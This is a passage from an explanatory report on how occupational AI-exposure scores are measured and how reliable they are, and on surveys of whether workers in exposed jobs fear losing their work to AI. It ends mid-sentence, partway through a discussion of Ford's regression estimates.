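# How occupational exposure shapes public judgments of AI harms, and what regulators should infer

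## What exposure to AI means and why it might colour judgments of harm

Occupational exposure to artificial intelligence (AI) is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or that people already use it for. Economists devised the measure to work out which jobs AI would change first. A high score does not mean that the job will disappear. If AI halves the time a paralegal spends on research, her employer may cut her job, or she may take on more clients and work fewer late evenings, and her exposure score is the same in either case. Writers, analysts and software developers tend to rank among the most exposed, and dishwashers and stonemasons among the least.

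Pollsters and psychologists ask the public how harmful AI is across several types of harm, such as job loss, discrimination, privacy loss, fraud, misinformation and loss of human control. Regulators and AI companies can use the answers to decide what to deal with first. If people in exposed jobs rate AI as more harmful than everyone else does, the reason could be knowledge, self-interest or fear. A translator who has corrected machine output for three years may know more about its failures than the average respondent. She also has an income to protect, and she may simply find the technology frightening, as many people in unrelated jobs do. A regulator would have reason to interpret her rating differently in each case, but an average score for "exposed workers" does not distinguish between these reasons.

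### Stakes, dread and familiarity

Personal stakes are what a person could gain or lose from AI, mainly in their own work. If these stakes drive judgments of harm, exposed workers should worry more about their own jobs, especially where AI replaces people instead of making them more productive. Stakes would not explain greater worry about harms unrelated to work. For example, a bookkeeper's job gives her no more reason than a roofer's to fear political misinformation.

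Dread is the sense that a hazard is catastrophic, uncontrollable and imposed on people. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed the idea by having people rate hazards on scales. Dread depends more on the hazard than on the respondent's job. A bookkeeper and a roofer would probably dread loss of human control over AI about equally, and both may rank it above a biased hiring tool that is much more likely to affect them.

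Familiarity is how well a person knows AI, and researchers usually measure it by how often the person uses it. The direction of its effect on judgments of harm is harder to predict. Regular use may make a chatbot less mysterious, but it may also show people how much of their job the chatbot can do. Familiarity should still lead two people in the same occupation to judge harms differently if one uses AI every day and the other never does.

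Three kinds of judgment help distinguish these explanations. Perceived job threat is a person's belief that AI will take or damage their own job. Sociotropic concern is worry about how AI affects other people or the country, apart from its effects on oneself. A fairness judgment is about whether an AI decision, such as one on a loan or job application, treats people rightly.

| Explanation | Risk to one's own job | Harm to society | Fairness |
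|---|---|---|---|
| Personal stakes | Worry rises with exposure, most where AI replaces workers | Occupations differ on job loss and little else | People call a decision unfair when they stand to lose by it |
| Dread | Worry follows a feeling of having no control, whatever the occupation | Catastrophic harms rank high in every occupation | People object to decisions they had no say in, even favourable ones |
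| Familiarity | Users and non-users in the same job differ, in either direction | Users give more weight to faults they have met and less to those they have only heard about | Users judge by the errors and successes they have seen |

These are deductions from the definitions, and all three forces can act on one respondent. Two of them, stakes and familiarity, also tend to occur together. A programmer has more to lose from AI than a plumber and has probably spent more hours using it. If stakes raise her worry while familiarity lowers it, a survey of programmers and plumbers could show no difference even though both forces are strong. The interpretation of such a survey therefore depends heavily on whether its exposure score reflects what workers stand to lose or how much they use AI.

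### How researchers turn a job into a number

Most exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks and the abilities they require. The Felten index is based on the abilities. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) describes the method, which uses a matrix linking ten applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, to 52 human abilities. The matrix gives each ability an exposure score. An occupation's score combines its ability scores, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of how prevalent and important each ability is in that occupation. The result ranks occupations against one another and does not measure the percentage of a job that is exposed to AI.

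Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, went through the tasks instead, 19,265 of them. Human annotators and GPT-4, at that time a new model from OpenAI, judged whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) would cut the time a task takes by at least half with no loss of quality. They gave a task the label E1 if the model could do this alone, E2 if it could do so only once somebody had built further software around it, and E0 if it could do neither. The best-known summary, the beta score, is

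β = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks.

The half weight reflects the extra investment that the software needs. Counting only E1 tasks gives a lower bound, alpha. Counting both labels in full gives an upper bound, which the 2023 paper calls zeta and some later papers call gamma. On the beta score, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than half exposed. Felten's index and beta both measure theoretical exposure, which researchers score by judging what AI could do from descriptions of the work. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately did not distinguish tasks where AI helps workers from tasks where it replaces them, but a study of personal stakes needs that distinction.

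Suppose an occupation has ten equally weighted tasks. AI alone speeds up three of them, AI with added software speeds up another four, and AI makes no difference to the remaining three. Alpha is then 0.3, beta is (3 + 0.5 × 4)/10 = 0.5, and zeta is 0.7.

Suppose people use AI for only one of the ten tasks. Observed exposure, which is measured from records of actual AI use, will be much lower. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report from the AI company Anthropic, builds such a measure from conversations with the company's Claude models. It counts a task only if the task is feasible under Eloundou's labels and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks where the model assists a person get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. The ten-task occupation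 scores 0.1 if people automate the one task, and 0.05 if they only use AI as an aid. Such gaps are common in the real data. In computer and mathematical occupations, beta was 94% of tasks and observed exposure was 33%, and 30% of all workers were in occupations with zero observed exposure.

Conversation records leave out people who had no conversations with AI. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers directly, in four waves of a national US survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they performed and which of those AI regularly helped with. Their adoption index is the share of workers who use AI, calculated for an occupation or a task. If 40 of every 100 workers in the ten-task occupation use AI for that single task, the occupation's adoption rate is 40%.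 The same job can therefore correctly have a beta of 0.5, an observed exposure of 0.05 or 0.1, and an adoption rate of 40%.

The choice of exposure measure matters for research on attitudes. Data entry keyers rank among the most exposed occupations on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure, with 67% of their work covered, and customer service representatives rank higher still. Yet Bick and colleagues found that only 27% of data entry keyers and 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI at work. These findings are compatible because much of the customer service traffic reaches Claude through software that companies connect to it, so the representatives may never use a chatbot themselves. They may have a lot at stake but little familiarity with AI. Chief executives, 80% of whom use AI at work, are familiar with it and perhaps have much less to fear. A researcher who classes both groups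 as "exposed" mixes familiarity and personal stakes as explanations for their judgments of harm.

### How far the scores agree

In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a paper on working conditions, Yu (2026) reports a strong correlation of 0.83 between two theoretical exposure scores, the beta score and the Felten index, across 780 occupations. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Yu cautions that both scores draw on O\*NET, so the agreement does not come from independent sources.

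Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, scored how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a system practises against a goal that a computer can check. Their index correlates with beta at 0.91. When they removed every task that needs a human body, such as laying stone or washing dishes, the correlation fell to 0.38, and to −0.10 against the version of beta scored by human annotators. Most of the original agreement therefore came from both indices giving physical tasks low scores. Within desk work, the two indices rank jobs differently. Editors and physicists, for example, score high on beta and low on the training index, because AI saves them time on work that is hard to check automatically. Using a different approach, Rai (2026) also finds, in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, that the Felten and Eloundou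 scores largely reflect how much of a job is cognitive.

Theoretical exposure scores predict actual use only in part. Bick and colleagues found that adoption rates across occupations correlate at 0.73 with the Felten index, 0.70 with zeta, 0.63 with beta and 0.21 with alpha. For a 2018 score of exposure to machine learning, the correlation was 0.08.

Exposure scores also depend on who assigns them. In the original study, Eloundou and colleagues found that human annotators and GPT-4 gave the same label to 65.6% of tasks on the beta score. On alpha alone they agreed on 80.8%, but this is only slightly better than chance. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, and random labelling at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The correlation between the two sets of alpha labels was 0.22.

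Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the exercise with three newer models, giving each the same rubric and tasks. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold depending on the model, and agreement on individual tasks was as low as 57%. When they changed the model that did the scoring, an estimate of AI's effect on county employment went from significantly negative to insignificantly positive. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rates them much lower, so a survey that compares exposed with unexposed workers could put accountants in either group, depending on which model's scores it used. Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), wants researchers to publish the range of estimates instead of one number.

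Some exposure scores are stable across models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored occupations with their own rubric, using three models from different developers, and the scores correlated at about 0.97. Part of the reason may be that the rubric first sets every physical task to zero. About 44% of tasks get a zero at this step, and the models agreed on it for roughly 95% of tasks. But agreement on individual tasks was also high, at 0.87 to 0.90, which suggests that a detailed rubric gives more stable results than the broad one in *GPTs are GPTs*.

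Another weakness of the Eloundou scores is their age. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that they describe what a language model could do in early 2023, for US occupations, on tasks whose output somebody can verify. A study that matches them to attitudes from 2026 therefore compares those attitudes with the abilities of a much weaker AI.

### What a noisy score does to a link with attitudes

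Suppose that every occupation has a true level of exposure and that the published score is this true level plus random error. Espinal Maya (2026), in *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, gives the standard result for a regression, which estimates how much an outcome rises for each unit of exposure. Random error pulls the estimate towards zero by the factor

λ = Var(true exposure) / [Var(true exposure) + Var(error)],

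where Var is the variance, or spread, across occupations. A correlation shrinks by the square root of λ. If the true correlation between exposure and worry is 0.30 and the error is as large as the signal, λ is 0.5 and the researcher will find about 0.21.

The correlation between two models' scores gives a rough estimate of λ, and equals it if the models are equally noisy and err independently. Espinal Maya had Claude and GPT models rate how far AI could assist with individual tasks. Two Claude models correlated at 0.76, but they correlated with GPT-4o-mini at only 0.41 and 0.31, though this last comparison used just 114 tasks. With these values, a true correlation of 0.30 between exposure and worry would appear as 0.26 in the best case and 0.17 in the worst. The two Claude models still correlated at only 0.73 after task scores were averaged by occupation, which should have reduced the noise.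 A weak link between exposure and worry in a survey is therefore poor evidence that the true link is weak.

That is the benign case, because random error only hides things. Error that follows a pattern can invent them. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment and 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, while food preparation workers are 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. A score that rests on such records mixes how useful AI is for a job with how many people in that job have taken to it. In their derivation, the researcher's estimate equals the true effect multiplied by

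sk / (s²k + 1),

where s is how far the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and k is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the remaining error. With s = 1 this is ordinary shrinkage, and k = 1 halves the effect. But with s = 0.5 and k = 10 the estimate comes out 1.43 times too large. In their employment data, replacing consumer Claude records with those of business customers, and changing nothing else, reversed the sign of the result.

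People who like AI use it more, so exposure scores based on usage records will tend to be higher for occupations with many enthusiasts. A researcher who compares these scores with workers' worry about AI may find that exposed workers are less worried than others, even if exposure itself makes people more worried.

An occupational score also gives every accountant the same number, although people with the same job title vary a great deal in how much they use AI. Bick and colleagues found that occupation explains less than 20% of the variation in which workers use AI, and that the zeta score explains about 8%, a correlation of roughly 0.28. If using AI correlated at 0.30 with some attitude, and exposure affected the attitude only through use, the correlation between exposure and the attitude would be about 0.28 × 0.30, or 0.08. A survey that relies on job titles can therefore miss an effect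 of familiarity almost entirely, and asking people about their own use is a much better test.

### Selection, and what random assignment can settle

Better exposure scores would not solve the harder problem of selection, where the groups being compared already differed before the thing being studied, as when optimists choose to use AI. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of US workers with those at zero exposure in the three months before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The exposed group earned 47% more and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female, and 17.4% of it had a graduate degree, against 4.5% of the unexposed. Pay, sex and schooling may all affect how a person answers a question about technology. The scores agree best on the divide between desk work and manual work, so the part of exposure that researchers measure most reliably is also the part most closely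 linked to education and income.

The usual remedy is statistical control, which means comparing people with similar schooling, pay and so on. This can change a result considerably. In Yu's data, jobs with higher beta scores have less dull, dirty and dangerous conditions, but the association shrinks from −0.34 to −0.09 after controlling for the physical demands of the work. However, researchers can only control for differences that have been recorded. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* lists other ways exposed occupations may differ, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work and exposure to tariffs. Any of these could unsettle workers who then blame AI.

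Personal temperament is harder still to record. When Bick and colleagues tried to predict whether a worker uses AI for a given task, the task alone explained 11% of the variation, and adding education, race, sex and age raised this to 13%. Allowing for each worker's personal tendency to use AI raised it to 44%. The background questions in an ordinary survey therefore miss most of what makes someone a user. Bick and colleagues also found that people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to 0.43 more tasks than newer users did. Experience may have taught them to use it more widely, or the keenest people may have started first. The comparison alone does not show which explanation is right, and the same ambiguity applies to any finding that regular users worry less about AI than other people do.

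Random assignment removes confounding from unmeasured traits such as optimism. If chance decides who receives a treatment, the treated and untreated groups will differ beforehand only by luck, so a gap between them larger than luck would produce must come from the treatment. In a survey experiment, respondents randomly receive different information or tasks before they answer the same questions. The method also avoids the noise in exposure scores, because the researcher knows who received what.

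Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be accountants, but they can randomise whether participants read a paragraph about what AI will do to accountancy, whether they spend an hour with a chatbot, or how a loan decision is described to them. Each method tests one explanation more cleanly than a survey can. The paragraph changes how people see their stakes, the chatbot session changes their familiarity with AI, and the loan descriptions can vary who gains and who had a say. These experiments measure the effect on the people who took part, often within minutes. They do not show whether ten years in an exposed occupation would have the same effect.

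## Surveys of whether people in exposed jobs fear for their own work

In most large surveys, people in exposed jobs are more likely than others to expect that AI will take their own work. The gap is moderate, and its size depends on how researchers define an exposed job and how they word the question.

### How much more exposed workers worry

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 US workers in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They drew respondents from a commercial survey panel and weighted the answers to match the working population. Their main question asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the respondent would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. Workers in more exposed occupations, meaning those with higher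 beta scores, averaged 21%, and workers in less exposed occupations averaged 16%.

Hartley and colleagues did not ask this question in the first wave. In waves two to five they asked only people who used generative AI at work, and they first asked non-users in the sixth wave, in March 2026. That wave's interview ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. The 20% average therefore describes workers in March 2026 who had heard of generative AI, and it has no earlier equivalent. Hartley and colleagues do not say which waves they used to compare more and less exposed jobs. If they included waves two to five, part of the comparison covers only AI users, and those in less exposed jobs, such as roofing, are probably not typical of their occupations.

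Answers also varied widely around the average, with many workers hardly worried and a large minority very worried. Among workers who did not use AI in their jobs, the mean answer was 18%, but 53% put the risk below 5%, so the other 47% must have given answers that averaged between about 33% and 38%. Among AI users, the mean was 25%, with 40% putting the risk below 5% and 10% putting it above 50%.

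The five-point gap between more and less exposed jobs is not adjusted for workers' age, pay and schooling, so those characteristics may explain some of it. Random error in the beta scores, however, would make the true gap look smaller than it is.

*What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a much larger survey. An automated interviewer asked 80,508 users of Anthropic's Claude models open questions about their hopes and fears for AI. Claude then read the answers, inferred each person's occupation, and judged whether the person had said that AI was already replacing their role or soon would. For every 10-point increase in an occupation's observed exposure, the share of people who described a threat to their own job rose by 1.3 points. People in the most exposed quarter mentioned the worry three times as often as people in the least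 exposed quarter.

A slope of 1.3 is consistent with a threefold difference if few people in the least exposed jobs mention a threat. At this slope, data entry keyers, with 67% of their work covered, would be about nine percentage points more likely to mention one than people in occupations with no observed exposure.

Anthropic's survey has several weaknesses, most of which the company acknowledges. The respondents were volunteers with personal Claude accounts, so the sample left out exposed workers who avoid AI or use it only through their employer. Respondents were not asked directly whether they feared for their jobs, so a worried accountant who spent the interview talking about her novel would be counted as unworried.

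Another problem is that Claude inferred people's occupations from clues such as the last thing they had used a chatbot for, so an accountant who had just used one to repair a website could be counted as a web developer. People who talk about their work are also more likely both to reveal their occupation and to mention a worry about it. But the enthusiasm that inflates usage-based scores should make exposed workers look calmer than they are, so that bias cannot explain Anthropic's result.

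### Office workers, manual workers and social class

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which the polling organisation More in Common ran in June and July 2026 with support from Google DeepMind. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought it certain, very likely or somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened routine manual workers, so people seem to have noticed that AI is different.

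The Indian respondents could have inflated this gap. Jacobs recruited them online, 84% of them were white-collar workers, and he found them more concerned about automation than respondents in the other three countries. If each country supplied about the same number of workers, Indians made up roughly 29% of the white-collar group and 15% of the manual and service group. If Indian workers were 30 points more likely than the others to expect replacement, and occupation made no difference within any country, the pooled data would show a gap of about four points. The actual gap is nearly twelve, so most of it must have another cause.

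The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* seems to contradict Jacobs. It reports a survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, which Florian Stoeckel and his colleagues conducted with the polling company YouGov in spring 2025. Averaged across the countries, a third of respondents saw generative AI as an opportunity for their job security, a third as a threat, and a third as both. In Britain, 58% of people who called themselves working class saw a threat, compared with 32% of those who called themselves middle or upper class. In most of the countries, women were more likely than men to see a threat, and in all eight, people over 30 were more likely to do so than younger people.

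Part of the conflict comes from the job categories. Jacobs counts clerical and sales staff as white-collar workers, though many of them may consider themselves working class. The University of Exeter's *Research shows stark social divides in AI use in the workplace* reports that, in another survey by the university, 41% of people in professional and managerial roles saw AI as a job opportunity, against 25% in administrative, sales or service roles. A split between office and manual work groups chief executives with clerical staff, who have more to lose from AI and use it far less.

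The questions also differ, since Jacobs asked whether AI was likely to replace the respondent's job and Stoeckel asked whether it was a threat or an opportunity. People may expect AI to replace their job and still expect to do well from the change, and Jacobs found many who did. Among respondents who expected AI to replace their job, about half of those who valued work mainly for its purpose, company or status thought AI would improve the availability of work in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

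In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (2025), a representative survey of workers in Great Britain, 24% expected to lose personally from AI at work and 10% expected to win. These expectations correlated with expert exposure scores, but education, gender, age and employment sector mattered too. Political views are weaker evidence of what exposed workers expect. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of Western Europe, found that people in more exposed occupations were less likely to support redistribution or the left and more likely to support the mainstream right. This might suggest that they don't fear losing out, but in the British survey expected winners and losers supported redistribution to a similar degree. Together, these surveys suggest that exposure is a better predictor of whether people expect AI to do their work than of whether they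 expect to suffer for it.

### Heavy users and productive users

Hours of use are another measure of closeness to AI, besides occupation. Hartley and colleagues found that each extra ten hours a week of AI use at work was associated with a 3.2-percentage-point higher expected chance of losing one's job, after controlling for broad occupational group, gender, race, age and education. Ten hours is a large difference, since the median user reported five hours a week. AI users put their chance of losing their job at 25% on average, compared with 18% for non-users.

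In the eight-country study, the pattern is reversed. In Britain, 48% of people who did not use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, against 21% of users. In Hungary, 29% of non-users and 16% of users did. The answer options can explain at least some of the disagreement between the studies. In the eight-country study, a user who expected AI both to help her and to endanger her job could choose "both", and so was not counted in the "threat" group. Hartley and colleagues instead asked for the probability of losing the job, which the same person might put at 30%. Neither design can separate the effect of using AI from differences in who chooses to use it.

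Hartley and colleagues favour the idea that workers learn about AI by using it. They split AI users at the median level of fear and compared what each group used AI for. Of the more fearful group, 16.9% used it for programming and 18.9% for technology design, compared with 12.8% and 12.9% of the less fearful group. The less fearful group used it more for writing (48.5%, compared with 33.9% of the more fearful). Hartley and colleagues interpret this to mean that people who use AI to draft text see it as a helper, while people who watch it write working code see it do the core of their job.

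However, this comparison does not allow for occupation, which may matter more than the task. Programmers and lawyers use AI for different tasks, but they also differ in pay, job security and legal protection. Lawyers are among the people who most often use AI for writing, and those who use it at work put their risk of losing their job at 10.9%, compared with 26.4% for software developers. Marketing agents also write with AI a great deal, but the survey's small sample of 14 put their risk at 38.4%.

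Older data show a different pattern for technical work. *AI as a threat?* (2025) analyses posts from 72 Reddit forums for particular professions between 2009 and 2024. People in professions that rely on mathematics and problem-solving expressed less concern about displacement. Forum posts are a poor sample of any profession, but the dates may also matter. Most of these posts were written when AI could do little mathematics or programming, so a programmer in 2019 had good reason not to worry.

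Survey findings conflict most on people whom AI makes more productive. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate how much faster or slower each respondent's work had become, on a scale from 1 to 7. The share who described a threat to their job followed a U-shape across this scale. People whom AI had slowed down were worried, including artists and writers who found it too rigid to help them but feared it would flood their market. Among everyone else, worry rose steadily with speed, and people with the largest speedups were among the most worried.

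The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports almost the opposite. It surveyed a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 US household heads in December 2024 and December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they had felt more productive at work since the introduction of AI, and said whether they worried about losing their job to it. Worry was lowest at the two ends of the productivity scale. After adjusting for income, location, industry, age, education and gender, 6.4% of those who strongly disagreed were worried, compared with 21.2% of those who were neutral and 6.1% of those who strongly agreed.

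The two surveys could clash because the low ends of their scales contain different people and the high ends measure different things. Nearly half of the Boston Fed's sample strongly disagreed that AI had made them more productive, and for most of them AI did none of their tasks, so they had little reason to worry. Anthropic's slowest group had tried Claude and found that it did not help. At the high end, Anthropic measured speedup, while the Boston Fed measured whether people felt more productive. Someone whose two-hour task now takes 15 minutes may wonder what she will do with the rest of the day, whereas someone who says she feels more productive has already judged the change to be good for her work, and perhaps for her standing with her employer.

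Occupation may also explain part of the rise in Anthropic's data. Software developers reported some of the largest gains and have highly exposed jobs, and Anthropic's comparison of worry with speed does not adjust for this. The Boston Fed's estimates adjust for industry, which removes some of the difference between, for example, a software company and a school.

The Boston Fed's calm group, the workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive, is also very small, at 6% of the workers in the analysis. Each wave had about 1,300 people, not all of them in work or in contact with AI, so the group is probably fewer than 80 people per wave. A worry rate of 6.1% would amount to about five of them, and a few different answers could have changed the result noticeably. The finding that neutral workers worry most is based on more people, about 21% of the sample. The Boston Fed's researchers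 suggest that these workers use AI for some tasks without gaining much from it and feel that they are falling behind. Of the neutral group, 19% said they had faced new and unmanageable expectations at work since AI arrived, compared with 9% of the calm group.

### How the wording changes the number of worried workers

Both repeated surveys show rising worry. In the Boston Fed's survey, the share of workers who worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5% at the end of 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Among respondents with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%, though the panel includes few of them. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of US workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year before. Gallup asked about technology in general, but AI probably explains much of such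 a large one-year increase.

The different surveys still give very different totals, mainly because each counts something else as worry.

| Source | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Fed | US workers, December 2025 | Agreeing that one is worried about losing one's job to AI | 10% |
| Anthropic | Claude users | Raising economic displacement, for oneself or others, in an open interview | About 20% |
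| Hartley and colleagues | US workers, March 2026 | Average expected chance of losing one's job to AI in two years | 20% (an average, not a share of workers) |
| *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* | British workers | Expecting to lose personally from AI at work | 24% |
| Saad | US workers, 2026 | Worrying that technology could make one's job obsolete | 27% |
| University of Exeter | Adults in eight European countries, spring 2025 | Seeing AI as a threat and not also an opportunity | About a third |
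| Jacobs | Workers in four countries, mid-2026 | Thinking it at least somewhat likely that AI will replace one's job in ten years | 37% |

Surveys report higher percentages when they ask about a longer period or use a word like "likely" instead of "worried". A person can think it somewhat likely that AI will do her job by 2036 without worrying about it. The results in the table therefore do not show a trend, and a regulator who compared the Boston Fed's 10% with Jacobs's 37% would wrongly conclude that fear had almost quadrupled in half a year.

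Answers depend even more on whether the question is about the respondent's own job or other people's. In the Boston Fed's 2025 survey, 10% of workers feared for their own jobs, but 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transport, 3% feared for their own jobs and 65% expected such cuts in their industry. These workers may know of reasons their own jobs are safe, or they may share the common belief that bad things mostly happen to other people.

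### Whether the fear is accurate

Workers predict ordinary job loss fairly well. Hartley and colleagues cite a New York Fed survey in which US workers in 2024 put their chance of losing their job within a year, for any reason, at 13% on average. The actual rate in a large government survey was 16%. Workers' expectations of losing their jobs to AI are much harder to reconcile with actual job losses. An average expected risk of 20% over two years amounts to about 10.6% a year, so if both averages were accurate, AI alone would account for about four-fifths of the total job loss that workers expected in 2024. AI would also have to put about 0.9% of workers out of their jobs every month, while about 1.1% of employed people now become unemployed each month for all reasons.

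Nothing of this size has happened so far. Hartley and colleagues tested whether outcomes in occupations with high beta scores worsened relative to those with low scores after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They used job advertisements up to February 2025 and monthly moves out of work up to November 2025. Occupations with predicted AI use ten percentage points higher had 2.7% fewer advertisements (standard error 2.7 points) and a monthly rate of moving into unemployment that was 0.14 points higher (standard error 0.12). Neither difference is statistically significant.

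These estimates rule out mass displacement but not substantial harm. The data are compatible with an 8% fall in job advertisements and a rise of 0.37 percentage points in the monthly rate of moving into unemployment, which would be an increase of about a third on a base of 1.1%.

Hartley and colleagues got a different result in one check, where they replaced beta with Anthropic's observed exposure. Advertisements fell by 11% for every ten points of predicted AI use, a statistically significant result. They give it little weight because companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI, so weak hiring could lead to high AI use rather than the reverse. This objection is reasonable, but it does not rule out that AI contributed to the fall. The estimates for layoffs were insignificant with either score.

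Payroll records show losses among young workers in particular. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They too found no widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

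It is uncertain whether AI caused this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, some differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern than the ADP records. Other evidence points to AI. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment is flat or rising where AI mostly assists workers. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

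The two studies can be reconciled because Hartley and colleagues measured layoffs among workers of all ages, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among the young comes mainly from reduced hiring. A company can stop recruiting junior analysts without laying anyone off. Surveys of fear also miss reduced hiring, since they ask people with jobs whether they expect to lose them and leave out graduates who cannot find a first job. Workers with jobs may therefore be right that AI is reducing the demand for their kind of work but wrong about who will suffer first. Worry is at least greater among younger workers, where the hiring gap appears. Anthropic found early-career respondents much more likely than senior ones to describe a threat to their jobs, and Jacobs found workers aged 41 or under more likely than older ones to expect replacement.

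Workers also report few job losses to AI so far. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Jeffrey Dixon reports a poll of 1,250 employed US adults about how AI affected their work between 2023 and 2026. About 3% had lost a job to AI, 6% had moved into a role it created, and 9% had received a promotion linked to it. The true share who lost a job is probably higher, because the poll covered only people who were employed at the time and so missed anyone who had lost a job to AI and was still looking.

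None of this can refute what workers expect. In March 2026, respondents were estimating their chances up to March 2028, and Hartley and colleagues tested the fear with data that ended before the whole sample was asked the question. The technology has also improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A lack of layoffs up to 2025 is evidence about what employers did with much weaker systems, while many were still working out how to use AI.

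The record so far is evidence against the claim that AI has already displaced workers on a large scale. It is also a reason to doubt that one worker in five will lose a job to AI by 2028, unless employers change their behaviour quickly. Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are correctly forecasting future losses or misreading their experience of a technology that will mostly reshape jobs. They first asked AI users for a two-year forecast in about March 2025, so from about March 2027 researchers can test the earliest forecasts against what happened to workers in the same occupations.

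## Surveys of whether personal stakes shape views on wider harm and regulation

Surveys give only limited support to the idea that workers who fear for their own jobs also judge AI more harshly in general and want stricter rules for it. If many people did reason this way, public support for regulating AI would partly be a demand for job protection. But many people expect AI to change working life mainly for others, and people's type of job predicts their views on regulation much less well than their belief about whether AI is dangerous. Part of that difference arises because asking whether AI is dangerous is close to asking whether it needs rules.

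### Impact on workers in general and on oneself

The Boston Fed's respondents were far more likely to expect AI to cut jobs in their industry than to fear for their own jobs. A similar gap appeared in a survey that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out. Pew asked employed adults whether AI would have a major, minor or no impact on workers generally and on themselves over the next twenty years. Of the 5,145 people whose answers Ford (2026) analysed in *Substance or Spectacle?*, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves.

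The 40% excludes the roughly 16% of employed respondents who were unsure or gave no answer. Counting them as not expecting a major personal impact lowers the figure to about a third.

Ford calls both answers "concern", but Pew asked about impact, which can be good or bad. Under Ford's reading, an engineer who expected AI to double her output and salary would count as personally concerned. The survey therefore measures how much people expected AI to change work, and only indirectly whether they expected harm.

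Ford's estimates imply that, of every 100 workers, about 37 expected AI to have a major impact both on workers generally and on themselves. Another 34 expected a major impact on workers generally but not on themselves, and only two or three expected one on themselves alone. Nearly everyone who expected a major impact on their own work therefore expected one on other people's too. Personal stakes in their own work can hardly explain the views of the 34 who expected only a general impact, and they make up almost half of all those who expected a major impact on workers generally.

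### How Ford measures the link

Ford wanted to know whether people who use AI heavily are more likely to apply their view of workers in general to themselves. Leaving out the intercept's technical details, his equation is

P = a + θS + λH + δ(S × H) + controls + error.

P is 1 if a worker expects a major personal impact and 0 if not. S is 1 if the worker expects a major impact on workers generally. H is 1 for heavy users, the 35% of the sample who said they used AI several times a day or almost constantly. The controls are industry, age, income, education, sex, race, region and whether the worker lives in a rural area. Ford also reweighted the light users to match the heavy users' mix of these characteristics.

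Because P, S and H can only be 0 or 1, the coefficients are differences between groups of workers. Among light users, θ is the difference in P between those who expect a major general impact and those who do not, which Ford calls the translation rate. Among people who expect no major general impact, λ is the difference in P between heavy and light users. The translation rate is higher by δ for heavy users, making theirs θ + δ.

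Ford estimates θ at 0.400, λ at 0.002 and δ at 0.103. The translation rate is thus 0.40 for light users and 0.50 for heavy users. The same result appears in the share of each group that expected a major personal impact:

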